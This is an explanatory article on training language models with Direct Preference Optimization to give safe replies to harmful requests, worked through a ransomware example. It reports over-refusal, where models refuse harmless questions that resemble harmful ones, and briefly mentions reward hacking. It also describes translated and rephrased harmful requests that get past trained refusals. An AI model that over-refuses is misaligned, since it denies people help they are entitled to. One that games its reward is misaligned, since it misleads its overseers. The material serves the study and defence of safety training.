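# Using Direct Preference Optimization to train language models to give prescribed safe replies to harmful requests

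## Safe replies, preference pairs and the training stages behind them

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of replies to the same request, one of which the developer prefers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a general way to fit models to human preferences. Developers now also use it to make chat models respond safely to harmful requests.

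Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that will encrypt every file on an office network and demand a ransom. The chatbot could decline and offer to explain how an office can protect its backups, or it could supply working code. A developer stores the request and both replies as a preference pair. The preferred text is the safe reply, which may be a refusal, a redirection or a limited answer, and the dispreferred text is the harmful reply, which gives the help requested. DPO then adjusts the model's parameters so that the safe reply becomes more probable relative to the harmful one than it is under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training.

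### The probability of a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and whatever it has already written, and the software that runs the model either draws a token at random from that distribution or takes the likeliest one. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, with π for the model, x for the request and y for a reply of T tokens:

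π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Products of this kind shrink quickly. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of that reply is 100 × ln 0.8, or about −22.3. A log-probability is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean a more likely reply. An increase of 2.3 means the reply is roughly ten times as likely.

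A model can refuse often even though any single refusal is so improbable, because it can word a refusal in many ways and their probabilities add up. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, estimates this total for each request by adding the probabilities of 22 manually reviewed refusal openings. Across five models, the sum lay between 0.52 and 0.92 before fine-tuning on harmful examples and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterward. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it fell from 0.86 to 0.05. In random sampling, the share of replies that open with a listed refusal would therefore fall from about six in seven to one in twenty. The measure covers only the first words of a reply, and a reply can open with an apology and then help anyway.

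DPO trains on complete responses. Each preference pair contains only one wording of a refusal, so the developer relies on training to make other wordings more likely too.

### From pretraining to preferences

A model usually goes through two kinds of training before DPO. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation of Apertus, an open model family led by the Swiss institutions ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, including hazardous knowledge. For example, material that helps a model explain to an administrator how ransomware spreads can also help it write ransomware.

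Rafailov and colleagues note that the people who wrote all this text had a wide variety of goals, priorities and skills, and a developer will not want the model to imitate all of them. In their example, a model should be aware of a misconception that half of the population believes, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. They describe the task as selecting the desired behaviour from a much wider stock of knowledge and abilities. For ransomware, this means changing the model's reply while leaving its knowledge largely unchanged.

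Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In SFT, the developer trains it to reproduce example replies, and it learns to answer as an assistant. The examples can include safe replies to harmful or sensitive requests. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that developers generated about 116,000 such question-and-answer pairs for Jais 2, a family of Arabic-centric models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the companies Cerebras and Inception. About 50,000 of the pairs cover general risks, and about 66,000 cover matters sensitive in the Arab world.

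An SFT example contains only the reply to imitate, so it does not train the model specifically against the harmful alternative. Preference training adds a comparison between the two replies. Rafailov and colleagues note that preference data is also often easier for people to supply, because they judge which of two replies is better instead of writing an expert reply.

Until DPO, the most successful way to learn from such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT model writes two replies to each of many requests, and people mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to score replies so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people prefer. This prediction usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer the first reply is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the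 two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a first score that is higher by 2 gives about 88%. In the final phase, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model to raise the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over replies has moved from that of the reference model. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and discourages it from producing only a few high-scoring replies.

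### Why DPO replaced the reward model

RLHF produced capable chat models, but it is awkward because it involves training more than one model and generating text throughout the reinforcement learning phase, which takes a lot of computation. PPO also needs a critic, an additional network that estimates how well a reply is likely to score. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking as a common failure, in which the language model finds replies that score well without being good.

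Rafailov and colleagues found a simpler way to optimize the same objective. For any given reward, the model that best balances score against penalty is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Conversely, given a model and its reference, the change in a reply's probability gives the reward for which that model would be optimal, up to a term that depends only on the request and cancels when one compares two replies. The developer therefore needs no separate reward model and can fit the language model directly to the comparisons, using the kind of loss used to sort items into two classes. No reinforcement learning or text generation takes place during the training itself.

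In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO and matched or improved on its reply quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue. These results made DPO a credible and much simpler alternative, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes a model robust to deliberate misuse. DPO's equivalence with RLHF applies to the best possible model under the Bradley–Terry assumption, and a real training run on a finite set of preference pairs may produce a different model.

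The simplification is also convenient for safety training. In the original procedure, people compare two samples from the SFT model and choose the one they prefer. A developer with a policy on ransomware already knows which reply should be preferred and can construct the pair accordingly. For instance, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili used such pairs to teach a small chat model which categories of request to refuse (*Index SLM Technical Report*).

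Two other technical reports from 2026 describe DPO on larger models. The developers of Jais 2 trained it on more than 200,000 preference pairs in a stage meant to produce a "safe and helpful assistant". However, the pair categories that *Jais 2* mentions are general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following, and it credits DPO with gains in instruction following and general chat quality, so its safety results are weak evidence for DPO as a safety method. Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then DPO. Xu and colleagues released the 70-billion-parameter version directly after the DPO stage.

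### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a model safe with respect to ransomware may mean that it gives a particular safe reply when asked, that it never gives a harmful reply, or that it lacks the ability to write ransomware. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

A model can avoid harm without refusing. *Jais 2* describes repeating an existing Arabic safety test of about 5,800 prompts, with the language model GPT-4o as the judge. The developers read a random sample of replies and found that many of those labelled unsafe were harmless. For the region-specific questions, one item in the judge's instructions was whether the model refused to answer. The developers rewrote this item to accept either a refusal or an unbiased answer that attacked none of the parties involved. On a disputed border or a contested election, a balanced answer is arguably the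 better reply, but a test that looks only for refusals will count it as a failure. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which trains the model Gemma-4-12B-it with DPO, also separates refusal behaviour from semantic safety, meaning whether the content of a reply is safe.

The reverse also happens, when a model refuses the requests on which it was checked but gives harmful help elsewhere. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took 200 harmful English requests from the benchmark HarmBench and built translated variants across 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, gave unsafe help on none of the original requests but on 13.7% of the translated variants. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the rate fell from 13.0% on the originals to 5.3% on the variants. A model's results on one set of requests in one language are thus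 a poor guide to its results on others.

A low rate of harmful replies also doesn't mean that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model trained to refuse everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. In the same tests, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe help on none of the English originals but refused 31.8% of harmless requests with similar phrasing. The 31.8% figure is probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

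Safety instructions can make a model's replies safer without removing any of its knowledge. When the Jais 2 developers put such instructions in front of each conversation, the average share of safe replies from their 70-billion-parameter model rose from 88.3% to 95.6% on the Arabic test. The instructions changed none of the model's parameters, so any knowledge of weapons or fraud stored in them remained. Researchers use another family of methods, called unlearning, to remove the knowledge itself.

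DPO trains the particular safe reply directly, because the loss is calculated from the probabilities of that reply and the harmful one. Whether the model stops giving harmful replies in general depends on how far the training carries over to requests, wordings and languages that weren't in the pairs. The loss doesn't measure what the model knows, so a model can become very unlikely to print ransomware on request while keeping all the knowledge needed to write it. DPO also favors the safe reply only relative to the harmful one. If the probability of the safe reply halves while that of the harmful reply falls to a hundredth of its former value, the ratio between them rises fiftyfold and the loss falls.

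## The DPO loss, worked through on one harmful request

The DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra. Here x is the request for ransomware, and y is any possible reply to it. The preference pair contains a safe reply s and a harmful reply h. The model being trained is π_θ, with parameters θ, and the reference model is π_ref. All logarithms are natural, written ln.

### From a penalized reward to a loss

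RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes the average reward r(x, y) minus the penalty for leaving the reference model:

E[r(x, y)] − β × E[ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

where E is the average over requests and over replies sampled from π itself. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is positive.

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization. Because r/β is the same as ln e^(r/β), the two terms then combine into a single logarithm:

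E[ln( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)) )]

This expression would itself be a Kullback–Leibler divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not add up to one over all replies. The remedy is to divide them by their sum, the normalising term

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

This adds −ln Z(x) to the expression, which does not depend on π and so has no effect on which model is best. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore

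π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A small β makes this model very sensitive to reward. At β = 0.1, raising a reply's reward by 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other reply's by e^10, or about 22,000. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.

Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, since it is a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 replies of 100 tokens alone. DPO gets around this by solving the last equation for the reward:

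r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer s to h is σ(r(x, s) − r(x, h)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Both replies answer the same request, so both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π* gives the margin:

m = β × [ln(π_θ(s | x) / π_ref(s | x)) − ln(π_θ(h | x) / π_ref(h | x))]

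The expression in square brackets is the relative change: how much the log-probability of the safe reply has risen since the start of training, minus how much that of the harmful reply has risen. The model's implied probability that people prefer the safe reply is σ(m), and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^−m)

DPO minimizes the average of L over all pairs. For each pair, the training program needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of both replies under both models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code.

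In theory, dropping Z(x) makes no difference, because adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a request changes neither what people prefer nor which model is best. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of rewards that differ only by such constants corresponds to exactly one model. But the proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over replies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a model with a limited number of parameters can represent only some of the possible rewards, so there may be no setting of θ that produces the best model in the derivation.

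### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, which collects the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter:

∇L = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ ln π_θ(s | x) − ∇ ln π_θ(h | x)]

The two terms in the bracket have equal coefficients. One raises the log-probability of the safe reply, and the other lowers that of the harmful reply. The weight, σ(−m), is the probability the model implies for the wrong preference. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 3.5, so pairs the model already separates well have little further influence. If the model has moved in the wrong direction on a pair, the margin is negative and the weight is above 0.5.

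Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate when they left out this weight and only raised one probability while lowering the other. The main text of their paper gives the weight correctly, but an appendix prints it as σ(m), which would concentrate training on the pairs the model has already learned.

The gradient is also multiplied by β. At the start of training the margin is zero, so the combined factor is β/2, and halving β halves the first step. Kruzhilov (2026) checked this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Across a twentyfold range of β, the size of the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%.

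### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the safe reply a log-probability of −40 and the harmful reply −30. The numbers are invented, but such a gap is plausible for a model that has had no safety training. The harmful reply is then e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the safe one. The table shows how the values for this pair change during training with β = 0.1.

| Stage | Safe reply | Harmful reply | Relative change | Margin | Loss | Weight |
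|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Early in training | −38 | −33 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Replies equally likely | −35 | −35 | 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Outcome A | −35 | −60 | 35 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Outcome B | −60 | −85 | 35 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

The loss starts at 0.693 (ln 2) for any pair. Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so the margin is zero whichever reply is more likely. The starting loss therefore doesn't indicate whether the model is safe.

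Early in training, the loss has fallen by almost a third, but the harmful reply is still about 150 times as likely as the safe one. The safe reply becomes the more likely one only when the relative change exceeds the original gap of 10, which means a margin above 1 and a loss below 0.313. This threshold differs from pair to pair. If the reference model had favored the harmful reply by 40 instead of 10, the loss would have to fall below 0.018. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the loss at which a model begins to rank a pair correctly depends on the reference model's log-ratio, and that even mild errors in the reference model can make this loss very low. The average training loss can therefore be 0.3 while the harmful reply is still more likely in many pairs.

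In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models like this one, which have improved on their reference but still favor the dispreferred reply. They show that even the best model under the RLHF objective favors that reply if the reference model's bias toward it is at least as large as the reward difference divided by β. In the example, the best model favors the safe reply only if the reward difference exceeds 1, which under Bradley–Terry means that more than 73% of people prefer the safe reply. If only 60% did, the best model would still make the harmful reply almost 400 times as likely as the safe one.

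Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases. That is hard to reconcile with Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proves that the two methods have the same best model if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the loss uses the true preference probabilities. Yang and colleagues' result is more convincing as a warning about starting from a badly biased reference model.

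They also argue that training can stall before the safe reply becomes more likely than the harmful one, because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. This problem gets worse as β times the initial gap increases. In the example, the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time the two replies are equally likely, so training still pushes strongly toward the safe reply. With the same β and an initial gap of 40, the weight would have fallen to 0.018.

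Outcomes A and B have the same margin, loss and weight, but the models are very different. In A, the safe reply is about 150 times as likely as before training, while in B it is about 485 million times less likely. B's loss is just as low as A's because the log-probability of the harmful reply fell by 55, compared with 20 for the safe reply.

A model hardly ever produces a refusal with a log-probability of −40 word for word, so a drop in that refusal's probability would make no visible difference by itself. The drop matters because the same parameters also determine the probabilities of similar refusals, which may well fall too. Probabilities add up to one, so other replies must have become more likely. These could be better refusals, nonsense or a differently worded ransomware program. The loss would be 0.030 in each case, because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two stored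 replies have changed relative to each other.

### When everyone prefers the safe reply

In the derivation, β limits how far the model moves from its reference. This limit works when people disagree about which reply is better. Suppose 80% of them prefer the safe reply and 20% the harmful one, and the data contain both kinds of judgment. The average loss is then lowest when σ(m) = 0.8, at a margin of 1.39. Reaching this margin takes a relative change of 13.9 at β = 0.1 but only 2.8 at β = 0.5. Going further would raise the loss, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to its reference on this pair.

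When everybody prefers the safe reply, no finite margin minimizes the loss. The loss is ln(1 + e^−m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows and approaches zero without reaching it. For example, doubling the margin from 3.5 to 7 lowers the loss from 0.030 to 0.0009.

Azar and colleagues explain this in terms of the reward. The Bradley–Terry model gives a preference probability of exactly 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. In the formula for the best model, an infinite difference gives the dispreferred reply a probability of zero whatever the value of β. The penalty has less effect as preferences approach certainty.

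This can happen even when people disagree, because a dataset often contains just one judgment per pair. If 80% of people would choose the first reply and the developer asks one of them, the data will most likely show a unanimous preference for it. Safety pairs are a more extreme case, because the refusal is better than the ransomware under the developer's policy, and no pair in the dataset records the opposite judgment. Azar and colleagues treat unanimous preferences as a danger of small samples, but a safety dataset contains them by design, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove the problem.

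*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DPO for a model with a separate parameter for each reply, trained on pairs that have no replies in common. The loss approaches its lowest possible value for any model that gives every dispreferred reply a probability of zero and every preferred reply a probability above zero, however small. Such a model can put almost all of its probability on text that appears nowhere in the training data. In this setting, β can slow the approach to a degenerate model but cannot change which models bring the loss to its lowest value.

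They illustrate the danger with a toy model in which each token's probability is independent of the surrounding text. Training it on a single pair moves probability away from the preferred reply and toward strings that repeat one token, the one most overrepresented in the preferred reply compared with the dispreferred reply. If that token were "cannot" in a pair about ransomware, the toy model would drift toward "cannot cannot cannot". Real language models use context, so the example proves only that the loss can fall while the text becomes useless. The preferred reply loses probability faster when the two replies are similar, which matters for safety pairs in which the refusal repeats much of the harmful reply's vocabulary.

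The penalty also covers less in practice than in the derivation. In the RLHF objective, the divergence is an average over replies the model produces, so drift anywhere in its output is penalized. The DPO loss uses the reference model only for its probabilities of the two stored replies. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models trained with DPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness got significantly worse at unrelated commonsense and math benchmarks. Models trained with an alternative method that added a penalty for moving away from the reference model kept their performance, which is consistent with β not having restrained the drift.

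Real training runs end while the margin is still finite. The weight shrinks, the learning rate usually declines and the developer ends the run after a set number of steps. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting. They also suggest that RLHF may be less prone to this problem because, in practice, developers regularize the reward model. It therefore does not learn infinite differences, and the penalty still has some effect.

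If the stopping point determines how far the model drifts, the usual advice about β becomes less reliable. Lambert gives that advice: a large β keeps the model close to its reference, and a small β lets it move freely. Kruzhilov tested values from 0.0005 to 0.01 with a fixed learning rate and plain gradient descent. At the smallest values the model barely moved, because β also scales the gradient. The divergence per token peaked at 0.83 for β = 0.002 and was 0.54 for β = 0.01. He explains that training on a pair effectively ends once β × σ(−m) becomes too small to matter, and with a very small β it is too small from the start.

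These values of β are far below the 0.1 used in the worked example, and for larger values his results agree with the usual reading. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which adjust the step size to recent gradients, partly hide the effect, but he found that the model still failed to move with AdamW when β was very small. A developer who lowers β therefore can't assume that the model will move further.

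Losses from runs with different values of β are not comparable either. A relative change of 35 at β = 0.1 and one of 7 at β = 0.5 both give a margin of 3.5 and a loss of 0.030, though the first model has moved five times as far on the pair. In Kruzhilov's experiments, runs with nearly identical loss curves differed several-fold in their divergence from the reference model. Comparing such runs requires the log-probabilities of both replies as well as the loss.

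### Compared with fine-tuning on the safe reply alone

A developer could leave out the harmful reply and use SFT to teach the safe one. The SFT loss for the example is −ln π_θ(s | x), the negative log-probability of the safe reply. It is 40 before training, 35 in outcome A and 60 in outcome B. By this measure, A is better than before training and B is much worse, whereas the DPO loss is the same for both. The SFT loss also has a lower limit of zero, which it reaches when the model gives the safe reply a probability of 1.

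SFT, however, has no term for the harmful reply. Raising the safe reply's log-probability from −40 to −35 could leave the harmful reply at −30, still about 150 times as likely as the safe one. SFT could even make the harmful reply more likely, since both replies may discuss files, networks and encryption, and training on one can raise the probability of similar wording in the other. With a preference pair, the harmful example directly trains the model against such text.

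If both replies begin with the same ten words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out of the margin, so the gradient acts only from the first differing token onward. For example, if both replies open with the same restatement of the request, DPO would train only what follows, where one reply refuses and the other complies. SFT would train every token of the safe reply, including the restatement.

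Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone. On summaries of Reddit posts, this fine-tuning did not significantly improve the SFT model they started from. The DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is good evidence that the dispreferred reply carries useful information, but it may apply less to refusals, because preferences between summaries can depend on subtle differences, while one clear refusal may already teach a model much of what the developer wants.

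The term that provides the benefit also creates a risk, because the log-probability of the harmful reply has no lower limit and its decline alone can keep the margin growing. Lambert cites a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the preferred reply's log-probability drifted down. Pushing down the harmful reply moves probability to other texts, and the pair does not determine which ones, whereas SFT at least moves probability toward a text that the developer has chosen.

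SFT before DPO can make the safe reply more likely than the harmful one before DPO begins. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model, so they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred replies and then used it as both the reference and the starting point for DPO. Suppose SFT raises the safe reply's log-probability in the example from −40 to −25 and leaves the harmful reply's at −30. The safe reply is now ahead, and any positive margin keeps it ahead. The DPO loss still starts at 0.693, and it can still fall to 0.030 while the safe reply drops to −45, if the harmful reply drops to −85.

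## Deciding what the safe reply should say

DPO compares only the texts in its pairs, so the developer must decide what a safe reply should say before building any pairs. The table shows five kinds of safe reply to the request for ransomware.

| Kind of safe reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | "I can't help with that." |
| Varied refusals | "I won't write that program." In other pairs: "I have to decline this one." or "That isn't something I'll help with." |
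| Refusal with its reason | "Locking an office's files for ransom is extortion, and it could cut people off from records they need. I won't write this." |
| Redirection | "I won't write ransomware. If you look after an office network, I can help you plan backups and check that they restore properly." |
| Limited answer | "Ransomware makes files unreadable, and its operators demand payment for the key. Backups kept off the network limit the damage. I'm leaving out code and instructions for spreading it." |

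A safe reply can combine these approaches, for example by giving a reason and then a redirection. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a recent shift in research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives.

### Fixed and varied refusals

A fixed sentence is the easiest reply to check because reviewers approve only one text and a program can count exact matches. It also can't leak hazardous detail. But DPO has little room to raise the sentence's probability. If SFT has already brought its log-probability to −2, it can gain at most 2, which adds only 0.2 to the margin at β = 0.1. Any further margin has to come from lowering the probability of the harmful reply. The length of a refusal may also affect how well it survives later training.

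A stock refusal sentence doesn't help an administrator who wanted to test the office's defenses, and it can teach the model to refuse a request because of a single alarming word. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the safe replies were written. They then asked the models harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 46% of these questions when the safe replies in its training data were nothing but stock refusals.

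In another test, a refusal sentence was added only to replies to requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, a drop of eight questions out of 50. The share hardly changed for three other alarming words, but it fell from 60% to 42% for "money", so the effect wasn't confined to the chosen word.

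Varying the refusal sentence weakens this cue. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws each refusal at random from 20 templates to avoid overfitting to one pattern, and one comparison of DPO with unlearning uses 80 refusal strings. When Kim and Kim placed 15 differently worded refusals in front of the same explanations, Llama answered 55% of the harmless questions, compared with 40% for the stock wording. Leaving out the refusal sentence raised the figure to 65%, so varying the wording recovered only part of the loss. Varied wording also makes exact matching less reliable, because the model may produce a refusal that isn't on the list. The user still gets no help from a reworded refusal.

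### Refusals that explain themselves

If a reply gives a reason for refusing, an innocent user can see what the problem is and rephrase the request. But adding a reason after a stock refusal may not reduce over-refusal. In Kim and Kim's experiments, Llama did slightly worse with a refusal followed by a reason (40%) than with the refusal alone (46%). It did best (75%) when the training replies contained no refusal sentence and named both the requested action and its danger. When the refusal sentence came at the end of the explanation, Llama scored 56%.

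The most specific explanations made one model, Mistral-7B, less safe on direct harmful requests. It complied with 6% and 8% of them in two collections, compared with 1% and 0% when a stock refusal came first. On four collections that include disguised requests, Mistral complied with an average of 15% after training on reasons alone, compared with 27% after training on bare refusals. These results are from SFT. DPO could teach the same shortcut, since a stock apology and a harmful reply usually differ from the first word, but the size of the effect may differ.

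Another approach is to train the model to write out why a request is harmful before it answers. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* because they suspected that ordinary refusals rely on surface patterns. To test this, they switched off the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that best predicted correct answers to commonsense questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on those questions fell from 41% to 24%, while its share of safe replies fell only from 100% to 99.6%. The harmful prompts came from collections of mostly blatant requests, so the result is weaker evidence about requests whose harm is hard to recognize.

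Their SFT data combined 4,000 safety examples with 16,000 general ones. GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step rationale for each, which for a harmful request identified the harmful element and explained why the model should refuse. The fine-tuned model then wrote five replies to each of a set of disguised harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole reply from 0 to 1. Two replies became a preference pair if their overall scores differed by more than 0.5, with the less harmful one preferred. (An appendix appears to state this the wrong way round, with low harmfulness scores marking the rejected replies.)

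Ordinary DPO treats each reply as a whole. But in about 15% of the failures that Hu and colleagues examined, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning to a safe one. Their method therefore calculates one DPO loss from the reasoning tokens, L_r, and another from the answer tokens, L_a:

L = w_r × L_r + w_a × L_a

w_r = d_r / (d_r + d_a) and w_a = d_a / (d_r + d_a)

Here d_r is the difference in harmfulness between the two replies' reasoning, and d_a is the difference between their answers. If the reasoning differs by 0.2 and the answers by 0.6, the weights are 0.25 for the reasoning and 0.75 for the answer, so training concentrates on the answer. In practice, both weights are also multiplied by a constant, usually 0.2, to stabilize training.

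The formula gives the reasoning a negative weight when the preferred reply has the safer answer but the more harmful reasoning, because the differences then have opposite signs. This pushes the model toward the rejected reply's safer reasoning, but a loss with a negative weight has no lower limit. Anyone reproducing the method should check how the code handles such pairs.

The next table gives average attack success rates on SORRY-Bench, a test that rephrases harmful requests in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages.

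| Base model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT with reasoning | DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

Adding reasoning to the SFT data lowered the rate in every model before preference training. The last two columns are a poor test of the weighting because the DPO models had no reasoning stage and trained on different pairs. The weighted loss also did better in a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B that used the same pairs for both methods.

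On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the weighted method scored about 3 points below the reasoning SFT model for Llama-3.2-3B and within about 1 point of it for the other models. Hu and colleagues also cite Mistral's fall to 41.45% as a drawback of ordinary DPO. Llama-2-7B has the same score and standard deviation, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. Neither SORRY-Bench nor MMLU measures over-refusal, and the preference pairs contained only harmful requests, so it is unclear whether this training would also help the person asking about balloons.

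A model trained on well-written replies may still write poorly. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on safe replies in Hausa, a West African language. After SFT on 3,000 examples corrected by people, the model refused 40.5% of harmless requests, and an automated judge rated about 68% of its replies to harmful requests as low-quality Hausa. DPO cut refusals of harmless requests to 11.0% but raised the share of replies rated low-quality to 94–95%.

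They conclude that the model learned how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. But the original model already refused only 9.6% of harmless requests, and 96.2% of its refusals were low quality, so DPO may have undone much of the SFT. Either way, a developer who chose the wording carefully should read the model's replies again after DPO.

### Redirections and limited answers

A redirection helps people whose legitimate goal lies close to the harmful request. An administrator who asks for ransomware to test the office's recovery plan, for example, can test the backups instead. The suggestion has to fit the request, because advice to consult a professional becomes another stock phrase if every safe reply ends with it. Reviewers must also check that the suggestion isn't itself a step toward the harm.

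Partial answers give users more information than other kinds of refusal, and people seem to prefer them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies while imagining a benign or malicious motive. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Partial answers had less than half the negative effect of flat refusals on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction, and explanations and redirections fell in between. Participants liked full answers best even when imagining a malicious motive, so the ratings don't show which replies are safe.

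The partial answers in that study were deliberately vague and didn't indicate that anything was missing. That could mislead someone who relies on them, so a partial answer should state what it leaves out, even if users like it a little less. Zheng and colleagues also found that reward models often ranked partial answers below the other refusals. A developer who uses a reward model to choose the preferred replies could therefore unintentionally train the language model to avoid partial answers.

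The main argument against limited answers is that they can leak harmful information. A reviewer can approve "I can't help with that" at a glance but may need a specialist to judge whether a paragraph on malware is too detailed. Limited answers also resemble the harmful reply more than refusals do, which could worsen the loss of probability seen in Fisch and colleagues' toy model.

### OpenAI's safe completions

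OpenAI provides the most detailed evidence for limited answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which focuses on whether the model's output is safe instead of sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. The method uses SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

For SFT, a reasoning model received each request with the relevant safety policy in front of it, then wrote its reasoning and a reply. A judge model filtered out unsafe replies. The policy was then removed from the training examples so that the new model had to learn it. The examples showed three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

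In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. For example, if a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness, a limited answer scores 0.6, and both score 1 for safety, their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. A refusal that offers good alternatives can also get a higher helpfulness score.

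Multiplying helpfulness by safety doesn't make safety an absolute limit. An answer that leaks a little, with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.8, scores 0.72 and beats the fully safe limited answer. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much the safety model deducts for small leaks.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers judged that the extra failures were probably less severe.

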